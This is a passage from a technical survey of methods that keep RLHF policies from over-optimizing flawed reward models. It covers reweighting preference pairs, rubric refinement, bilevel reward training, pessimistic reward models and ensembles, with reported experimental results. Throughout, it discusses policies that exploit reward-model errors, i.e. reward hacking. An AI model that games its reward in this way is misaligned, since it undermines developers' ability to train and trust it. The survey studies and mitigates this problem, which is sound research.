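This approach leaves the reward model unchanged and steers the policy toward regions where the reward model's scores are more accurate. It protects less against errors that are not sharp. The researchers warn that a flat region can have the wrong score, and that gradient regularization might even favor such a region, though they did not observe this. A reward model's bias toward longer answers could be a non-sharp error if the score rises gradually with length.

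### Weighting likely responses

Weighted preference optimization (WPO) applies a similar idea to direct preference optimization (DPO). It multiplies the loss on each pair by the probabilities of both responses under the current policy (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). This weight is proportional to how often each labeled pair would appear if we drew pairs from the current policy and kept only those that already have a label.

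Like Shang and colleagues' weighted metrics, WPO in practice averages the probabilities per token. It also adjusts for how predictable the text is. Otherwise, a response to an open-ended prompt would get a low weight even if the policy had written it, because many words could plausibly come next.

Zhou and colleagues trained two models on comparisons of other models' responses and measured their length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4-turbo. WPO raised the average win rate over five runs from 20.6% to 24.4% for Mistral 7B and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3 8B. Without the adjustment for predictability, Mistral reached only 22.0%.

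Most of the benefit came from the weights on dispreferred responses. Weighting by the probability of the dispreferred response alone worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the preferred response alone usually did worse than DPO. This makes sense if the most useful comparisons are those that discourage mistakes the policy currently makes.

Ackermann and colleagues object that the correct weight is the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy gave response A with probability 0.3 and response B with probability 0.001, and the new policy gives them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.03. A appears 300 times as often as B in the old data. WPO gives A 10 times the weight of B, so A counts 3,000 times as much, although the new policy produces it only 10 times as often. Weighting by the ratio would instead give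 B 30 times the weight of A, so A would count 10 times as much as B, matching the new policy. However, developers can compute the ratio only if they know the old probabilities, and public datasets often mix responses from many models.

In the main experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, WPO beat DPO in three of the six settings and lost in the other three. In the first setting, for example, WPO had a win rate of 47.0%, compared with 43.7% for DPO, but in the chat task with Qwen it had 64.5%, compared with 67.6% for DPO.

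### Weighting misranked pairs

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *FocalPO* that giving less weight to pairs the reward model ranks wrongly worked better than giving them more, even though giving them more is a more direct reading of "weight the errors". Their method also modifies DPO, in which the policy itself serves as an implicit reward model. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that this model assigns to the labeler's choice. FocalPO multiplies this loss by p^γ, which reduces it on pairs where p is small. For comparison, they tried multiplying the usual loss by 1 − p, which puts more emphasis on those pairs.

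Differentiating the three losses shows how strongly each pair pulls on the gap between its two scores. A negative gap means the model ranks the pair against the label.

| Score gap | DPO | FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | DPO loss times (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The paper describes FocalPO as focusing on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. But at the setting used, misranked pairs still have more influence than correctly ranked ones, and pairs with a gap of about −2.2 have the most. FocalPO mainly limits the influence of pairs that the model misranks by a wide margin.

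With Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted win rate was 54.7% for FocalPO and 48.2% for DPO. With Mistral 7B, it was 22.5% for FocalPO and 20.6% for DPO. Emphasizing misranked pairs did worse than DPO. Multiplying by 1 − p changes the loss much more than FocalPO does, though, so a milder emphasis might have done less harm.

Emphasizing misranked pairs can backfire partly because labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and labelers judged independently, that rate would mean about 16% of labels went against the majority view. A reward model that matched the majority on 90% of pairs, with mistakes unrelated to the noise, would then disagree with the label on 23% of pairs. In 64% of those cases, the label would be the one that went against the majority, so extra weight on apparent errors would go mostly to unrepresentative labels.

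Such weights also change what the reward model learns. If 84% of labelers prefer one kind of response, the Bradley-Terry loss fits a reward gap of 1.63. If the minority's labels count three times as much, the gap shrinks to 0.53, and if they count more than about five times as much, it changes sign. FocalPO errs in the other direction and would widen the gap to about 1.82. Importance weights avoid this bias because they depend only on the responses, so both sides of a disagreement about the same pair get the same weight. They can still increase the influence of a wrong label if it belongs to a heavily weighted pair.

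Noise may not explain why FocalPO worked, since Liu and colleagues did not vary it. They cite earlier evidence that DPO rarely corrects the pairs it initially misranks, so the emphasis on those pairs may be wasted. For a decision-focused loss, disagreement with a label is therefore a poor measure of harm. Designing a useful weight requires information about the policy and a way to tell a reward error from an unusual label.

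### Choosing which responses to compare

Reweighting cannot help with kinds of responses that are missing from the data. The direct remedy is to sample responses from the current policy and ask people to compare them, but this takes time and money.

Retraining a reward model on new responses may help little without new judgments of those responses. Lang and colleagues proposed retraining with automatic labels. Their method groups several responses to a prompt by meaning and treats one from the largest group as preferred. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method, it did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings, including summarization with Pythia 1B, where it scored 57.1% and PPO scored 62.9%.

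R2M, a method from January 2026, instead updates the reward model using the policy's internal states. These states carry information about how the policy is changing, but using them makes the reward depend on something that training the policy can alter.

Samples from the current policy are not always the best ones to label either. Zhou and colleagues found that comparing the policy's own responses worked better than comparing other models' responses for Llama 3, but slightly worse for Mistral. They attribute the Mistral result to the lower quality of its samples, which gave the model little worth imitating. For both models, combining the policy's samples with responses from GPT-4-turbo worked best.

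A more targeted approach is to ask only questions whose answers could change which policy is best. Lindner and colleagues developed this idea in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021). For a single prompt, the difference in true performance between two candidate policies is

J(π₁) − J(π₂) = sum over y of (π₁(y) − π₂(y)) · r*(y).

A response that both policies give equally often cancels out of the comparison between them, however uncertain its reward is. Suppose both policies give response A half the time, and otherwise one gives B and the other gives C. Learning the exact reward of A would not help choose between the policies, but comparing B with C would show which policy is better.

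The method keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and finds candidate policies that would be optimal under some of them. It then picks the two candidates whose difference in performance is most uncertain and chooses the question expected to reduce that uncertainty most. In simulated control tasks, it matched or improved on earlier methods with significantly fewer questions. It has not been shown to work for a large language model, where finding each candidate policy could take a full training run.

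*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same problem in simulated robotics. Questions that seem informative about the reward function as a whole often concern behavior the current policy no longer produces, so the answers do little to improve it. The paper instead asks about recent behavior and uses recent experience more often in policy updates, which reduced the feedback needed.

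Asking only about the policy's recent behavior will usually miss excellent responses that the reward model underrates, because the policy rarely produces them. Response D under Model 2 in the earlier example is one such response. Comparing candidate policies can avoid this problem. To find such errors, someone has to propose responses that a better policy might give.

### Rubrics for the best responses

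*Chasing the Tail* applies this idea to rubrics. Its theorem implies that errors among high-scoring responses matter most under strong optimization. The initial policy rarely produces excellent responses, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. Adding 5,000 of these responses to an equal number from the policy did not improve an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this kind of reward model can learn superficial features of the stronger models' writing.

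They used rubrics instead. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, such as whether a medical answer recommends urgent imaging. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from the prompt alone. It then received two strong responses, identified how they differed, and revised the rubric to reflect those differences. In the iterative version, the current rubric was used to score a pool of responses, the two highest-scoring responses became the next pair, and the process repeated. This made the rubric more precise about differences between the best available answers.

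Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each set of rubrics. GPT-4.1 then compared each trained model's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from several strong models. The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B (high quality) and from the untrained policy (low quality).

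| Training | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy, high quality | Accuracy, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% | | |
| Imitating great responses | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% | | |
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
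| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Ties counted as wrong, so accuracies below 50% do not mean the rubrics were worse than guessing. Two strong answers often met the same criteria, especially under the initial rubric.

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair is the most informative. The great pair made the rubrics more accurate on high-quality responses and slightly less accurate on low-quality ones, yet it produced better policies in every domain, as the theorem predicts. The later rows fit the theorem less well, because adding pairs also improved accuracy on low-quality responses, and the diverse pairs gave the best policies even though their rubrics were slightly less accurate on high-quality responses than those from the four ordinary great pairs.

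The refined rubrics also delayed over-optimization. In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained with the initial rubrics or a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained with the iteratively refined, diverse rubrics did not decline until late in training. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the policies, so the win rates could partly reflect its own preferences. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria, also rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones.

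Later work supports the method as a strong baseline. In *RubricArmor* (2026), every rubric generator tested improved all three policies. *Chasing the Tail* was the strongest existing method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where *RubricArmor*'s method had a length-adjusted win rate 6.57% higher in relative terms.

### Rubric weights that follow the policy

The weights in a rubric usually reflect how important each criterion is to people. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that importance is a poor guide to what the policy can learn from at a given moment. Many important criteria are met by every response or by none, and the criteria that distinguish the policy's responses may not have the largest weights.

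POW3R changes the weights during training to emphasize criteria on which the policy's current responses differ, but keeps the human weights for evaluation. A criterion that a policy meets half the time has a variance of 0.25 across its responses, compared with about 0.02 for one that it meets 98% of the time. A criterion's contribution to the variance of the reward grows with the square of its weight, so giving the second criterion three times the weight of the first raises its contribution to about 0.18, which is still less than 0.25. POW3R would shift the balance further toward the first criterion.

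In GRPO, a criterion that all the responses in a group meet, or all fail, has no effect, because subtracting the group's average cancels its contribution to the reward. The new weights therefore matter only for criteria that some responses meet and others fail.

Across three initial policies and two datasets, POW3R did better than GRPO with fixed weights in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. Later experiments in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) suggest a modest gain in final quality. In those experiments, POW3R beat ordinary GRPO by about 0.9 points on average, while a newer method that estimates how difficult and how informative each criterion is beat GRPO by 1.7.

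These weights are meant to speed up learning by raising the reward variance, which is a different problem from the one importance weights solve. They do not make the rubric more accurate, and a criterion that rewards an exploit could gain weight as soon as some responses start to use the exploit.

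## Training the reward model through the policy it produces

Reweighting old comparisons and collecting new ones both change a reward model's training data, but the model's goal is still to predict labels. Bilevel training changes the goal. It puts one optimization problem inside another and repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward model (the inner problem).
2. Score the trained policy by some outer measure, ideally the true reward of its responses.
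3. Calculate how a small change to the reward model would change the trained policy, and so its score.
4. Change the reward model in the direction that improves the score.

Step 3 takes a lot of computation. Step 2 needs information about the true reward, which developers of language models usually lack.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg proposed the underlying idea in 2010 for agents in simulated environments. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) defines the optimal reward for a given agent and environment as the one that leads the agent to earn the most true reward after learning from it.

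An agent with unlimited data and computation would gain nothing from a substitute for the true reward, but a different reward can compensate for a real agent's limits. In Shang and colleagues' five-response simulation, for example, the policy found the best response sooner when the reward model underrated a mediocre one.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed a gradient method for finding such rewards, but it worked only for agents that choose actions by lookahead search. Zheng and colleagues extended the approach to agents that learn by policy gradients. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups both methods with later bilevel work on reward shaping, the practice of modifying a reward to speed up learning.

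In this line of research, the true reward is a known function, such as the score in a game. Evaluating a new policy requires only more simulation, so the outer problem can use true performance directly.

### The gradient through the policy

Let φ be the reward model's parameters and θ the policy's. F(φ, θ) is the inner objective, such as the average score minus a KL penalty, and G(φ, θ) is the outer one. Subscripts stand for derivatives, and θ\*(φ) is the policy that training produces.

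At the inner optimum, the policy gradient F_θ is zero. It must stay zero when φ changes and the optimum moves, so differentiating with respect to φ gives

F_θφ + F_θθ · dθ\*/dφ = 0, and therefore dθ\*/dφ = −F_θθ⁻¹ · F_θφ.

This is the implicit function theorem. The chain rule then gives the outer gradient:

dG/dφ = G_φ − F_φθ · F_θθ⁻¹ · G_θ.

- G_φ is the direct effect of the reward parameters on the outer score. It is zero if that score is simply the policy's true reward.
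- G_θ is the effect of the policy's parameters on the outer score.
- F_φθ is the effect of the reward parameters on the policy gradient, that is, how hard a change in the reward model pushes the policy.
- F_θθ⁻¹ is the inverse Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the inner objective, and its inverse converts a push on the policy into the distance that the optimum moves.

If θ and φ are single numbers and F = φθ − kθ²/2, the optimum is θ\* = φ/k, and the formula correctly gives dθ\*/dφ = 1/k. If the curvature k is 0.01, the optimum moves 100 times as far as φ does. A large policy can have many directions with little curvature, and small errors in estimating that curvature cause large errors in the outer gradient. If a direction is completely flat, the inverse does not exist.

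The Hessian of a large language model is far too big to store. Iterative methods for solving linear equations can avoid storing it because they need only its products with vectors. But the formula holds only at the inner optimum, so each outer update still needs a policy that has almost finished training.

The KL penalty allows a shortcut when each response has its own adjustable probability. Changing φ changes log π_r(y) by 1/β times the difference between ∂r/∂φ for that response and its average. The performance J, which includes the penalty, therefore changes at the rate

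dJ/dφ = (1/β) · Cov(δ, ∂r/∂φ),

where the covariance is over responses drawn from the optimized policy and δ is the reward error, r\* − r. No matrix has to be inverted. One gets the same step by minimizing Var(δ)/(2β) while holding the policy's distribution fixed. The variance formula only approximates the regret, but the gradient calculated in this way is exact.

That gradient can be small even when the regret is large. Model 2 in the four-response example swaps the scores of the two best responses and has a regret of 0.81 at β = 0.25. Raising the score of the best response, D, improves performance at a rate of only 0.07 per point, because the policy produces D less than 1% of the time. At β = 1, the regret is smaller (0.31) but the rate is higher (0.19). Bilevel training would therefore start slowly on one of the errors that matter most under strong optimization.

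### Alternatives to the inverse Hessian

The implicit gradient also has a theoretical problem. Average reward is not a concave function of the policy's parameters, so several policies may be optimal for the same reward model, and θ\*(φ) then has no well-defined derivative. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, avoid this by training the reward model and the policy together. With f as the outer loss, they minimize

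f(φ, θ) + λ · (best score any policy could reach − score of the current policy).

The second term penalizes the policy for falling short of the optimum under the current reward model. Each step first runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy for that reward model. The gradient of the penalty with respect to φ is then λ times the difference between the average of ∂r/∂φ under the nearly optimal policy and its average under the current policy, which involves only first derivatives.

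A precise solution needs a large λ. If f lies between −1 and 1 and the policy may fall short by at most 0.01, the theory requires λ to be at least 200, and the number of steps grows in proportion to λ. The method still has to train a nearly optimal policy at every step.

*Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025) keeps the implicit gradient but obtains it from the equation that the value of each state satisfies. With an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for varying its actions, the optimal policy is unique and depends smoothly on the rewards. The matrix in the derivative always has an inverse because the equation discounts future values by a factor γ < 1. The analysis assumes a finite number of states, and the matrix has a row for each. In text generation, every possible beginning of a response is a state,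 so the matrix would be very large.

Another approach, unrolled training, differentiates through every update of the inner training run. It does not require the policy to reach an optimum, but it has to store the run. For a policy with a billion parameters at two bytes each, saving the parameters at 1,000 updates takes 2 terabytes, not counting intermediate results.

*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) evaluates the policy that training returns without differentiating through the training run. The method replaces each reward with a random value that has the same average. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, for example, a reward of 0.5 becomes 2 with probability 0.625 and −2 with probability 0.375. The reward parameters then affect training only through these known probabilities, so the score-function method from the section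 on decision-focused learning applies to the entire run. The gradient estimate is correct on average, but the number of samples in the paper's bound grows as ε⁻⁸ when both levels must be accurate to within ε, so halving ε multiplies that number by 256.

This approach suits RLHF in one respect, because RLHF also stops before the optimum. A gradient computed through the actual training run would reflect the stalling and slow learning described earlier, which would be left out if the gradient were computed as though the policy were fully optimized.

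### Prediction error as the outer loss

All these methods can minimize regret if someone supplies the true reward. Shen et al. and Yang et al. do this for reward shaping, where their outer objective is the policy's return in the original task. For RLHF, their outer objective is still a prediction error, the Bradley-Terry loss, although it is measured on pairs sampled from the trained policy.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, introduced this formulation. They point out that in ordinary iterated RLHF, the reward model's loss treats the sampled pairs as given, although the pairs depend on the policy and therefore on the reward model. Their outer gradient has two parts:

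- the usual Bradley-Terry gradient on fresh pairs;
- a term for how changing the reward model would change which pairs the policy produces.

The second part uses the implicit function theorem, so it contains the inverse Hessian.

The experiments used simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World, where the method needed up to 63% fewer samples to solve a task. Policies for these benchmarks usually have at most a few million parameters. The experiments did not include language models.

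Shen and colleagues tested their penalty method on three Atari games, with preferences generated from the games' scores. The baseline was Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method, which alternates between fitting a reward model and training a policy. On Seaquest, the two methods eventually performed about equally well, but the baseline was less stable. On BeamRider and MsPacman, the penalty method scored higher than the baseline and about as high as an agent trained on the true reward.

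These results are encouraging, but on-policy prediction error can be lower for a reward model that produces a worse policy. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with true rewards 3 and 0, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β = 1. If the reward model scores them correctly, the trained policy gives the better response 95% of the time. Most pairs sampled from it then contain the same response twice, so their labels are random, and the average loss is 0.65. If the reward model instead shrinks the gap between the scores to 1.15, the policy gives the better response only 76% of the time. More of its pairs then contain both responses, which makes their labels easier to predict, and the loss falls to 0.56, the lowest possible value. However, the average true reward also falls, from 2.86 to 2.28.

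The term that PARL adds causes this failure, because it lets the reward model reduce its loss by steering the policy toward responses that are easy to compare. Leaving out identical pairs would fix the example, but different responses of equal quality are also labeled at random. PARL's results on robots suggest that the effect does not always dominate.

If one treats the sampled pairs as fixed, as ordinary iterated RLHF does, the Bradley-Terry update for each pair is proportional to

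σ(true gap) − σ(predicted gap).

The exact regret gradient for a KL-penalized policy contains (true gap − predicted gap) where the expected Bradley-Terry gradient contains σ(true gap) − σ(predicted gap). When both gaps are small, σ is nearly a straight line, so the two updates point in nearly the same direction. Sampling fresh pairs, labeling them and refitting the reward model therefore comes close to following the regret gradient. The main difference is that Bradley-Terry gives less weight to pairs with large gaps, because σ is about 5.5 times steeper at a gap of zero than at a gap of 3.

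Either way, someone has to judge the new policy's responses. Developers could measure its quality directly by asking people to compare its responses with those of a fixed policy, but small improvements are hard to detect. Distinguishing a 61% win rate from a 60% one by two standard errors takes about 19,000 comparisons for each policy. By comparison, InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings for about 33,000 prompts in total.

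The same judgments could also serve as ordinary training data, so a fair test of bilevel training should refit the baseline's reward model on the same number of fresh labels.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the inner problem. Shen and colleagues note that in the single-step case with a KL penalty, substituting the closed-form policy into their RLHF objective gives the DPO loss, except that DPO uses a fixed dataset instead of on-policy pairs.

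### From Data to Rewards

Some bilevel problems need no new judgments because recorded data can score any policy. Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, ask for the reward that makes a model trained by policy gradients assign the highest likelihood to a dataset. The inner problem trains the model to earn reward for outputs ŷ close to the recorded output y, with an entropy bonus of strength λ. The outer problem adjusts the reward, which has the form

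r(ŷ, y) = −(ŷ − y)ᵀ U (ŷ − y),

where the matrix U sets how costly an error is in each direction.

If the data are normally distributed around a linear function of the input, with covariance Σ, the best choice is U = (λ/2) · Σ⁻¹, which penalizes errors less in noisy directions. In a synthetic test with one adjustable reward parameter, 100 outer steps of 50 inner steps each brought that parameter close to the theoretical optimum.

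For larger problems, they compared two ways of choosing U. One estimates Σ from the data and applies the formula, and the other runs bilevel training with the implicit gradient. On two classification tasks, they used only the formula, with logistic regression as the model. The formula gave 82.0% accuracy on predicting credit defaults, compared with 79.8% for ordinary maximum likelihood and 75.5% for a plain squared-distance reward. On classifying poker hands, the accuracies were 52.4%, 48.6% and 38.2%, in the same order.

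They used both versions to predict the motion of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The table averages their results over three datasets. Lower is better in both columns.

| Training | Mean squared error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 4.74 | 0.56 |
| Squared-distance reward | 2.05 | 5.81 |
| Reward from the formula | 2.34 | 2.81 |
| Reward from bilevel training | 1.99 | 2.16 |

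Bilevel training found a better reward than the formula did, but ordinary maximum likelihood training still scored much better on likelihood, which the outer problem was meant to maximize. Benechehab and colleagues did not test whether an agent would plan better with these predictions, and they leave language models to future work. Their outer loss also doesn't measure regret for RLHF, because assigning high likelihood to recorded responses does not guarantee that a policy's own responses are good.

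### Pessimistic reward models

A developer who cannot get new judgments can still ask which policy would exploit the reward model most, and lower its scores there. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with a method called PET, which fine-tunes an ordinary reward model before policy training. The reward model minimizes, and an adversarial policy maximizes,

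(average score of the policy) − (average score of a reference policy) + λ · (prediction loss on the labeled comparisons).

The first two terms push down the scores of whatever the adversary produces. The last term stops the reward model from lowering every high score by requiring it to fit the labels. Subtracting the reference policy's score makes the objective depend only on differences between scores, which are all that comparisons can determine.

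Xu and colleagues restrict the adversary to best-of-n sampling. Among best-of-n policies, the one that selects responses by the reward model r gets the highest possible score under r, so solving the inner problem requires no training. At each step, they sample 64 responses to each prompt, take the one with the highest score, and update the reward model to lower that score relative to the reference response's score while also fitting a batch of comparisons.

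In adversarial training, updating the reward model does not require differentiating the adversary's policy with respect to the reward model's parameters. The adversary already maximizes the objective that the reward model minimizes, so a slight change in the adversary's policy has no first-order effect on that objective. Adversarial training therefore avoids the inverse Hessian, but this argument does not apply to bilevel problems in general.

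They tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1 billion parameters for both the policy and the reward model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model compared the results with human-written summaries. With best-of-64 sampling, the win rate was 39.2% for the pessimistic reward model and 32.0% for the ordinary one. The results for PPO were:

| Reward model | Win rate, KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate, no penalty | KL divergence |
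|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Pessimistic training prevented the collapse seen in ordinary PPO without a penalty. It barely improved on the best ordinary PPO setting, scoring 40.8% against 40.2%, although the judge preferred its summaries in 57.2% of direct comparisons between the two. The advantage was clearer in writing positive film reviews, where the true reward was a language model's estimate of how positive a text is. With about a quarter of the usual data, PET followed by PPO reached 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty.

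The theory behind PET covers less than these experiments. It guarantees that best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic reward model does nearly as well as best-of-n with any other reward function, provided that the labeled data cover the responses that the other function would choose. It also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, which excludes misspecification. The bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible score. For R = 5 this factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is weak unless the dataset is enormous.

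The theorem also does not explain why PPO succeeded. Best-of-64 can move at most about 3.2 nats from the policy it samples from, while the successful PPO policy had a KL divergence of 114. The adversary in training was therefore much weaker than PPO, which might have found exploits that the adversary missed. It apparently did not, but this is an empirical result for one small model.

PET is designed to correct only overrated responses. It lowers the score of any response that wins the best-of-n selection, even a good one. Only the labeled comparisons counteract this, and they don't support the score of an excellent response that is unlike anything in the data. PET would therefore not raise the score of response D under Model 2, and it could cause the reward model to underrate other good responses. Its objective is a cautious estimate of performance, not an estimate of regret.

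### Learning simulators against the worst policy

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, also train a model against an adversarial policy, but they let the adversary collect new data. Their model is a simulator of an environment. An agent trained in an inaccurate simulator can exploit its errors, much as a language model exploits those of a reward model. They look for the simulator M̂ that solves

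min over M̂ of max over policies π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

where V_π is the total reward that policy π earns, M is the real environment, and the reward function is known. If this worst-case gap is at most ε, the regret of a policy that is optimal in the simulator is at most 2ε. The simulator can underrate the truly best policy by at most ε and overrate the chosen one by at most ε.

Searching every policy for the largest gap is impractical, so Dann and colleagues convert the search into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. An agent acts in the real environment, and its reward at each step is the simulator's error in predicting what happens next. By Theorem 9, the worst-case gap is at most a constant times the most reward such an agent can earn. This is only an upper bound, although they call it a duality. The gap can be much smaller, because an agent can collect large prediction errors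 that hardly affect any policy's total reward.

The algorithm uses this agent to choose its data. A second network, the critic, learns to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones and so estimates where the simulator is wrong. The agent collects real transitions in those places, and the simulator trains on them. In a test with a narrow passage and strong wind, the random starting data rarely covered the passage. The critic detected the simulator's error there, and later rounds of data collection corrected it.

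They then tried five simulated control tasks. The initial data underrepresented sensitive regions, where the dynamics change abruptly, for example when a foot hits the ground. The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error.

| Task | All states, ordinary | All states, minimax | Sensitive regions, ordinary | Sensitive regions, minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
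| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

The minimax method reduced errors in sensitive regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On Pendulum, the overall error rose, as one would expect if the network gave up accuracy elsewhere to improve in those regions. The ordinary simulator trained only on the biased initial data, while the minimax method could sample where it was wrong, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the new objective from that of better data.

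A second experiment was fairer because both methods collected a million steps of real experience. The baseline gathered its data with an agent that maximized the task reward. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each simulator and ran them in the real environment. Policies trained in the minimax simulators came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline simulators failed on three. The networks had three hidden layers of 256 units, or roughly 150,000 parameters.

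Concentrating too strongly on errors made the method less reliable. On Hopper, capping the weight on each newly sampled example at 3 gave an error of 0.077 in sensitive regions. Raising the cap to 10 increased that error to 0.119 and made results vary much more between runs. Ordinary training gave an error of 0.140.

Dann and colleagues argue that the same objective fits RLHF, with the true reward in place of the real environment and the reward model in place of the simulator. They propose training a policy on the current reward model, having people judge its responses, adding those judgments to the data and repeating. They did not test this loop, and the analogy is imperfect. An agent can measure a simulator's error by acting in the real environment and seeing what happens. In RLHF, the error is unknown until someone judges the response, and a comparison gives only a noisy indication of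 which of two responses is better, not by how much.

The objective would also need to change. When a policy gives a single response to a prompt and any policy is allowed, the worst policy gives the response with the largest reward error. The reward model would then have to be accurate on every possible text, including nonsense that no trained policy would write. Limiting KL divergence would make the set of policies more realistic. The objective would also have to compare policies with each other, as PET does, because a constant added to all the scores for a prompt changes the gap but not the optimal policy.

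The minimax objective counts both overrating and underrating a response as errors, but the adversary in the proposed loop maximizes the reward model's score. Like other methods that label only the current policy's responses, the loop would tend to miss responses that the reward model underrates.

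## Ensembles and pessimism: acting on uncertainty about errors

A developer can also keep the Bradley-Terry loss, train an ensemble of reward models with it, and lower the reward for responses on which the models disagree. The labeled comparisons constrain all the models in the same way, so they should give similar scores to familiar kinds of response. On unfamiliar kinds, each model extrapolates from its own random starting point, and a wide spread is a sign that some of the scores are wrong.

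### Three ways to combine the scores

Let r₁, …, r_k be the scores that k reward models give to one response, and let r̄ be their average. The common rules are:

- **mean:** r̄
- **worst case:** the smallest of r₁, …, r_k
- **variance-penalized:** r̄ − λ · (average of (rᵢ − r̄)²), where λ sets the strength of the penalty

The rules can choose three different responses from the same scores. The table uses λ = 0.5.

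| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 5 | 4 | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0.67 |
| G | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | **1.67** |
| H | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **1.5** | 1.5 |

The mean selects F even though Model 3 scores it poorly. The worst-case rule selects H, whose lowest score across the models is the highest of any response, and the variance penalty selects G.

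The worst-case and variance-penalized rules need the models' scores to be on a common level, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure. If Model 3 scored every response to this prompt 10 points lower, its score would always be the minimum, and the other two models would have no effect on the worst-case rule. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small penalty on (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))² to the loss, which keeps each model's scores centered near zero. The mean needs no correction because a constant shift in one model's scores changes every response's average equally.

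One formula contains all three rules, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show. Imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the members with the lowest scores, but pays β times the KL divergence from equal weights. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

−β · log(average of exp(−rᵢ/β)).

As β grows, this approaches the mean of the scores, and as β goes to zero, it approaches the worst case. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals their mean minus 1/(2β) times their variance, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β as the KL penalty by default, though the two can differ.

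The variance penalty can be too large when β is small. At β = 0.25, it lowers response F's score to −6.3, far below the lowest score any member gives it, while the exact formula gives 0.27. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. With five members, its typical relative error is about 71%.

Uncertainty alone does not justify pessimism. A policy's performance is linear in the true reward, so if the ensemble's members accurately represented what the true reward might be, optimizing their mean would give the highest expected performance. Hahami and colleagues start from a different point and derive the same formula with the opposite sign, so that uncertainty raises the score. A developer needs another reason to be pessimistic, such as particular concern about bad outcomes or a suspicion that reward models tend to overrate the unfamiliar responses that optimization finds.

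### The first systematic test

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the three rules in a gold-model experiment modeled on that of Gao and colleagues. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five members, trained on identical data with different random seeds, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

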